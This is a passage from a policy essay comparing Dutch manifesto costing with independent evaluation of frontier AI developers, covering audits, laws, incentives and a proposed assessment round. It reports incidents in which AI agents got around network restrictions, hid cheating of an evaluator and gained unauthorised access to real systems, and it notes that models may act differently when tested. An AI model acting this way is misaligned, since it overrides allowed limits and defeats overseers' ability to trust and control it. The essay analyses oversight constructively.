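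Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for Transluce's work. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

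The public will learn less than the committee, because Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, this rule keeps the most important findings from the public. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details.

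### The White House Accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the American government. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four evaluators as a way of keeping this pledge.

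In December, the White House set deadlines, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

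Three American states have passed laws on the subject. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will also have to publish safety frameworks, but they must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

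Only Illinois makes audits compulsory. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

### Who takes part

Participation depends on how much a developer has to reveal. The table lists the companies involved in several arrangements, ordered from least to most demanding.

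| Arrangement | Developers |
|---|---|
| Published safety policies (METR's list of February 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Pledge to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| METR's pilot on internal models, early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Evaluators working inside the company, late 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI |

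The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of two public rankings that ask developers for information and compare the results. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce it, scoring companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In 2023 they scored ten companies using public information, and the average was 37. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 agreed. The average rose to 58, partly because companies disclosed things they had not published before.

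The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. That edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't mean every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. It uses public information and a survey of the developers. OpenAI answered the survey for the July 2025 edition, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) published the answers. OpenAI wrote that the American and British AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model before release, and that it had given outside testers early versions as well as the one it planned to launch.

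The July 2025 index also graded two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. But no Chinese company appears in the table above or among the 14 that submitted reports to the transparency index in 2024. Chinese developers are close behind the leaders technically. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones.

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Evaluators can test these models without the developer's permission and publish whatever they find. They still can't see the training data, the versions the developer uses internally, or how it monitors those versions.

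## Could reputation make AI developers submit to an independent monitor?

AI developers already react to each other's promises. When Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, his rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right although the details still needed work, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). But neither Musk's company nor Google had made a similar agreement by December.

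Dutch parties also had their manifestos costed partly because their rivals did. But since 1989 they have shared one bureau, one set of rules and one publication date, and AI developers have none of these.

### What others have proposed

People who want outside oversight of AI developers have mostly used finance as their model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a developer's confidential information and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. They argue that transparency alone can't create trust, because developers have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders would need experts to interpret the rest. They also want a body to check the auditors, like the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

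In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues worry more about who pays the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. To prevent this in AI, Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators.

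Rosenbacke and colleagues make the proposal closest to a costing round. A small independent body would ask every developer the same three questions: who inside the company can stop a model, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. It would set a deadline, publish its first judgements within eight weeks, and keep a public register of who had answered and who had not. To count as an answer, a reply would need a named person, a date, a number and a way of stopping the model that someone had used or tested, or an admission that nobody had. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea.

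*Who Can Say No?* takes bank supervision as its main model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests a role for the Government Accountability Office, but only in checking the AI that government agencies use. The office resembles a fiscal institution because it audits public spending for the US Congress. None of these works proposes a fiscal council as the model for monitoring AI developers, and the comparison with manifesto costing below does not come from them.

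### The parts of a costing round

| Part of the Dutch system | Counterpart for AI | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline | What people can already do with freely available models | Evaluators use different baselines |
| Fixed deadline | A yearly date for assessing each company | The White House accord has a date for hiring auditors, but not for results |
| Common method | The same questions and tests for every developer | Public rankings have this, but assessments inside companies differ |
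| Simultaneous publication | One report on all developers | METR published one on four companies |
| Publicly funded evaluator | A state institute, or a body funded by a levy | Britain has an institute, but no law made evaluation compulsory as of early 2026 |
| Audience that punishes refusal | Government buyers, insurers, investors and large customers | Pressure is weak and uneven |

The baseline matters as much here as it does for health care spending. Suppose 10% of beginners can break into a practice computer network with the help of a search engine, 25% with the best model that anyone can download, and 30% with a developer's new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the search engine but only five compared with the downloadable model. A developer free to choose the baseline would report the five-point increase. METR compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's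 own earlier pace, which was reasonable for METR's purpose but doesn't show whether Anthropic is moving faster than OpenAI.

A shared baseline would fix this, but it would change whenever somebody released a more dangerous open-weight model. Every other model would then add less to the existing danger and look safer, so the evaluator would have to publish each model's absolute result as well as its difference from the baseline.

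The deadline is harder to copy because developers release models throughout the year. The White House accord now has a date for hiring an auditor but no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial answer by proposing that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and protects its models from theft. These practices change slowly enough for a yearly review, and auditors could add shorter reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

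The accord also lacks a common method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the companies promised independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the companies left these terms undefined.

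Brundage and colleagues would at least label the differences, using four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. If the level appeared next to each result, readers would know that two favourable reports might rest on very different evidence.

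Publishing all the results together would protect developers that cooperate from being singled out. When METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed came out in November, no comparable figure existed for any other developer, so only Anthropic had to answer questions about it. A Dutch party with a poor result can point to its rivals' poor results in the same report. METR's pilot study of four companies came closest to this kind of joint publication.

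Britain's AI Security Institute is the nearest thing to a publicly funded bureau. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as more transparent than any voluntary scheme, but also reports that its mandate changed twice in fifteen months and no longer covers bias and discrimination. Frequent changes like these would make it hard for developers to prepare for evaluations and for the public to compare results from year to year.

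Public funding can come from compulsory industry fees instead of taxpayers. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the American audit board, which collects such fees from listed companies. They contrast it with the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust to cover six years and can't take it back, but the board depends on Meta to add more. If an AI evaluator relied on voluntary payments, developers could leave it without money by not paying.

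### Where reputation could work

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer could win customers by accepting scrutiny. A hospital that uses a model has to answer to its patients, and a bank to its regulator. Both can defend their decisions more easily if they can show who checked the model and who could have stopped it. The first developer to offer this evidence should sell more, and its rivals would have to follow. They concede that this happens only if buyers ask for the evidence and act on it, and that otherwise the first developer pays for the scrutiny and gets nothing back.

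They also give an example of voluntary supervision that later became law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because the banks settled payments with each other through the clearing house. AI developers don't belong to any association they depend on in this way. Companies that rent out computing power could exert similar pressure by insisting that developers be assessed, but some of these companies also develop AI or invest in developers.

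Cooperation can also reveal facts that an inspector wouldn't know to ask for. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Someone testing only the released models couldn't have found that traffic. An inspector with legal powers could have demanded the records, but would have needed help from the same engineers to know which ones mattered.

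OpenAI's disclosure of the incident led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found and disclosed three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. This is good evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt a rival's, though both companies already cooperated with outsiders more than most.

### Where the comparison breaks down

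The CPB mostly needs information that parties are happy to give, since they want people to know what they promise. The other facts, such as how many people pay a tax, come from the state, so Wim Suyker could estimate the costs of some parties' plans without their help. Nobody can assess a model that a company uses only internally without the company's help. A developer that refuses therefore runs little risk that an outsider will produce the missing result, and it gives up less by refusing than a Dutch party does.

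Even a developer that takes part can leave things out. Brundage and colleagues warn that small changes can have large consequences, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. An evaluator who sees 99% of what happens in a company may miss the part that matters. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers and using technical methods to account for all the computing power a company uses, but these methods still need research.

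Developers can also choose their evaluator, whereas Dutch parties have only the CPB. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the auditing industry, warns that careful auditors could lose work to careless ones unless common rules apply to both. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to stop developers from picking the most lenient.

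The companies also influence the rules, whereas Dutch parties complain about the CPB's rules but don't write them. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Meta's chief executive helped shape the White House accord, which Meta then signed.

The lack of an election day also affects how users can respond to a bad report. Dutch voters choose between all the parties on the same day, shortly after the costing results appear. An AI user may have chosen a model two years before the report comes out and built a business around it. Switching may then be expensive, and the developer may already have replaced the model that the report describes.

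Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. But people who support such a rule for every company may still use a product whose developer refuses monitoring. Dutch voters told pollsters that costing mattered, and two weeks later they made the PVV the largest party, although it had not submitted its manifesto for costing.

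### Who could play the part of coalition partners

In the Netherlands, parties feared coalition partners and rivals more than they feared ordinary voters. The closest equivalents for AI developers are organisations that spend or risk a lot of money on them. Most proposals describe what these organisations should demand, without showing that they do.

Governments are the most promising source of customer pressure because they buy a lot and can all use the same contract terms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive fields such as health and defence. They noted that this approach is limited because some developers don't sell to governments. Safe Superintelligence, for example, puts little emphasis on selling anything yet, so no group of customers can pressure it.

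Kalkar and colleagues report that a Connecticut pilot programme lets companies that pass an approved assessment use it as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. A California law of September 2026 sets out how evaluators can gain official recognition, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use them. These laws increase the supply of evaluators, and Connecticut's gives companies a modest reason to hire one.

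The White House has brought more developers together than any buyer has, but developers can easily refuse to sign its accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting and didn't sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, but it can't morally bind companies that never accepted it. Two weeks before the meeting, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never hide their reasoning from human auditors, so a customer could reasonably conclude that Microsoft objected to this accord and not to scrutiny in general.

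Insurers could charge less to cover AI that an independent evaluator has checked, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but in 2026 many were withdrawing cover instead. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market split over what to cover, with no clear standard. An insurer that excludes all AI has no reason to ask whether a particular model has been evaluated, so the exclusions put no pressure on developers that refuse evaluation.

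This could change if insurers returned to the market with conditions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government intervention to help create a working market. Even then, insurers would probably care most about ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a client's data. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

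Investors have more leverage when a company wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said in its listing documents that it had met its research threshold, but this is the company's own claim, not an outside assessment. Rosenbacke and colleagues want large funds to publish which developers have answered their questions, and to vote accordingly. But they also think investors have bet on developers moving quickly. The Information estimated that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. People who finance commitments of that size may not welcome a monitor whose findings could delay a product.

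Large customers already ask technology suppliers for independent security reports. Desai describes a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard security examination with technical tests repeated every quarter. This suggests businesses will pay for evidence about the agents they use. They have less reason to care about models a developer keeps to itself, although some of the most serious risks come from those models.

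All of these groups have the same problem the VVD had after the 2023 election. They can insist on an assessment only if they could deal with somebody else instead. There are few frontier developers, and a hospital that thinks one model is much better than the others may accept it without an assessment.

### One round from invitation to results

A costing round for AI developers might work as follows. The dates and questions are invented, but most of the parts come from the proposals above or from the Dutch system.

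On 1 February, the evaluator invites every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is the threshold for large developers in a draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. A developer can have a powerful model and hardly any revenue, so the evaluator also invites any company that has used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a single model. It publishes a baseline and four questions:

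1. What can the company's most capable model do, including models it uses only internally?
2. How much of its AI agents' work does the company monitor, and how often can testers get past the monitoring?
3. Has the company kept to its published safety policy?
4. Who can stop a training run or a release, and has anyone tested this?

Developers reply by 1 March. The fund's administrator, not the developer, then assigns a team to each company. The teams work from April to July with access to internal models, records and staff. Before starting, each team lists the evidence it needs, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, so that everyone can see later what it didn't get.

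In August, each company receives its draft and has two weeks to correct errors. It can ask the evaluator to withhold a trade secret or a security weakness, but an independent arbitrator decides whether to grant the request. If a company refuses to provide evidence, the team records "insufficient evidence" for that question. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a proper finding, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information.

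All the results appear on 15 September in a table with one column for each invited company. If a company declined, its column gives the date of its refusal and its reason in its own words. The evaluator could announce this format in the invitation, so that nobody could call it an attack on a particular company.

The fund would need a rule about who pays. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that no contributor to their own body should provide more than 20% of its money. The same cap here would limit any one company's influence, but the fund would need at least five contributors. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to take part, they could provide at most 40%, and foundations or investors would have to provide the rest. A company that refused to take part would avoid evaluation and also leave the evaluator with less money. A compulsory levy on all invited companies would solve this,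 but it would need a law.

### A refuser with loyal customers

Suppose a developer with annual revenue *R* is considering whether to refuse an assessment. Customers who want one provide a share *a* of its revenue, and a share *b* of that portion comes from those who could switch to another developer. Refusing then costs the developer *abR* a year. Let *L* be the net cost of taking part, which is the total of costs such as staff time and any damage from bad findings, minus the sales gained from good ones. The developer takes part if *abR* is greater than *L*.

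With revenue of $20 billion, *a* = 10% and *b* = 50%, refusing costs the company $1 billion a year. If it expects the findings to cost it $2 billion, it will decline. If several large governments start asking for assessments and *a* rises to 30%, refusing costs $3 billion and the company will take part. But if no customer can switch, *b* is zero and refusing costs nothing, however many customers complain.

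The round would therefore work best on a company that sells to demanding buyers and has close competitors, and worst on a company with a clear technical lead, even though that company's internal models most need checking. A company that sells mainly to consumers could probably ignore its column in the table, as the PVV ignored the costing, particularly if its users disliked the evaluator.

The list of refusals would still be useful. Journalists and legislators could ask a listed company about its refusal, and no company could claim it had not been invited. But they would learn nothing about the company's models from the entry, and they could not distinguish a company with good security reasons for refusing from one with something to hide.

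### A developer that writes for the test

Developers will prepare for questions they know in advance, and sometimes that is the purpose. If a company starts to monitor more of its agents because the second question covers this, the evaluation has been useful, just as manifesto costing is useful when it leads a Dutch party to replace a vague promise with a measure that works.

But the company could also raise the figure with little effort. Suppose it monitors 60% of its agents' sessions, and the other 40% includes long research tasks in which an agent could do real damage. If the company split harmless office tasks into many short sessions and monitored them all, it could raise the share to 90% without monitoring any more research tasks. To correct for this, the evaluator would have to weight the sessions by risk or draw its own sample from the dangerous ones.

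An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem the CPB doesn't face when it costs a tax plan. The evaluator could therefore publish its questions and scoring rules but keep the test tasks secret. It could also examine a random sample of records of the model's ordinary work from the months before the round, without disclosing in advance which days it would choose.

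A company might also present a safer version of its model than the one its staff use. JA21 did something similar when it submitted a package to the CPB that differed from its manifesto. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to choose the model from the company's own list of every model it runs, and state in the report exactly which version it tested. Kalkar and colleagues argue that no finding should carry over automatically to a later version.

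### Three ways to set it up

The round could be purely voluntary, as in the Netherlands. It could adapt the Australian system by combining voluntary access with a compulsory report on every developer. Or the law could require developers to take part, as Belgian law requires parties to do.

| | Purely voluntary | Voluntary access and a report on everyone | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a developer that refuses | The evaluator lists the refusal | The evaluator assesses it from outside | It breaks the law |
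| What the evaluator sees | What participants agree to show | Internal evidence from participants, public evidence on the others | What the law entitles it to see |
| Main weakness | Developers with the most to hide can stay out | The report on refusers misses their internal models | Developers may do only the minimum |
| New law needed | No | Only to compel reporting or disclosure | Yes |

A purely voluntary round could start soonest, and the companies that joined might be more open with an evaluator they had chosen to admit. But it would depend entirely on pressure from buyers and investors, who have applied little so far. Participation by Dutch parties also fell after decades of practice, so even a successful start would not guarantee that developers kept taking part.

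Refusing to cooperate would be less comfortable if the monitor also reported on every developer, including those that refused. In Australia, the PBO costs a major party's promises whether or not the party submits a list. An AI evaluator could likewise test every released model, compare each company's safety policy with what it is known to have done, and collect the incidents it has disclosed. The report could also cover Chinese developers, at least where they publish their models for download, although an American law might never apply to them.

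The Australian system works better, though, because election promises are public, and an AI evaluator would know much less about a developer that refused to be evaluated. It could learn more if, like Britain's financial regulator, it could order an independent expert review of a firm it was worried about and make the firm pay. An AI evaluator with that power could leave most refusers alone and examine those whose public record gave cause for concern.

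A legal duty would remove the advantage of refusing. Some developers want one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A company that already pays for evaluators has an interest in making its rivals pay for them too. Illinois already has such a law, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months.

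A legal duty can still leave a company with too much choice. Belgium's duty on political parties, for example, lets them pick the priorities they submit. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing AI regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have a safety policy. If the law only requires auditors to check whether a company follows its own policy, the company can pass by promising little. If the company may also choose and pay the auditor, a legal duty could produce worse information than a voluntary evaluation by an independent body.

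Voluntary access combined with a report covering every developer therefore looks the most promising for the next few years. It would let cooperative companies stand out, and it would not depend on every developer agreeing to take part. Lawmakers could later make the parts that worked mandatory, once evaluators had learned which questions they could answer reliably.

The signatories of the White House accord have already accepted that this might happen. According to Rugaber and colleagues, its text includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Developers that take part early could therefore help decide what the law later requires of everyone. That is a good reason for them to join, and a reason for legislators to change who chooses the auditor if they copy the companies' own arrangements.
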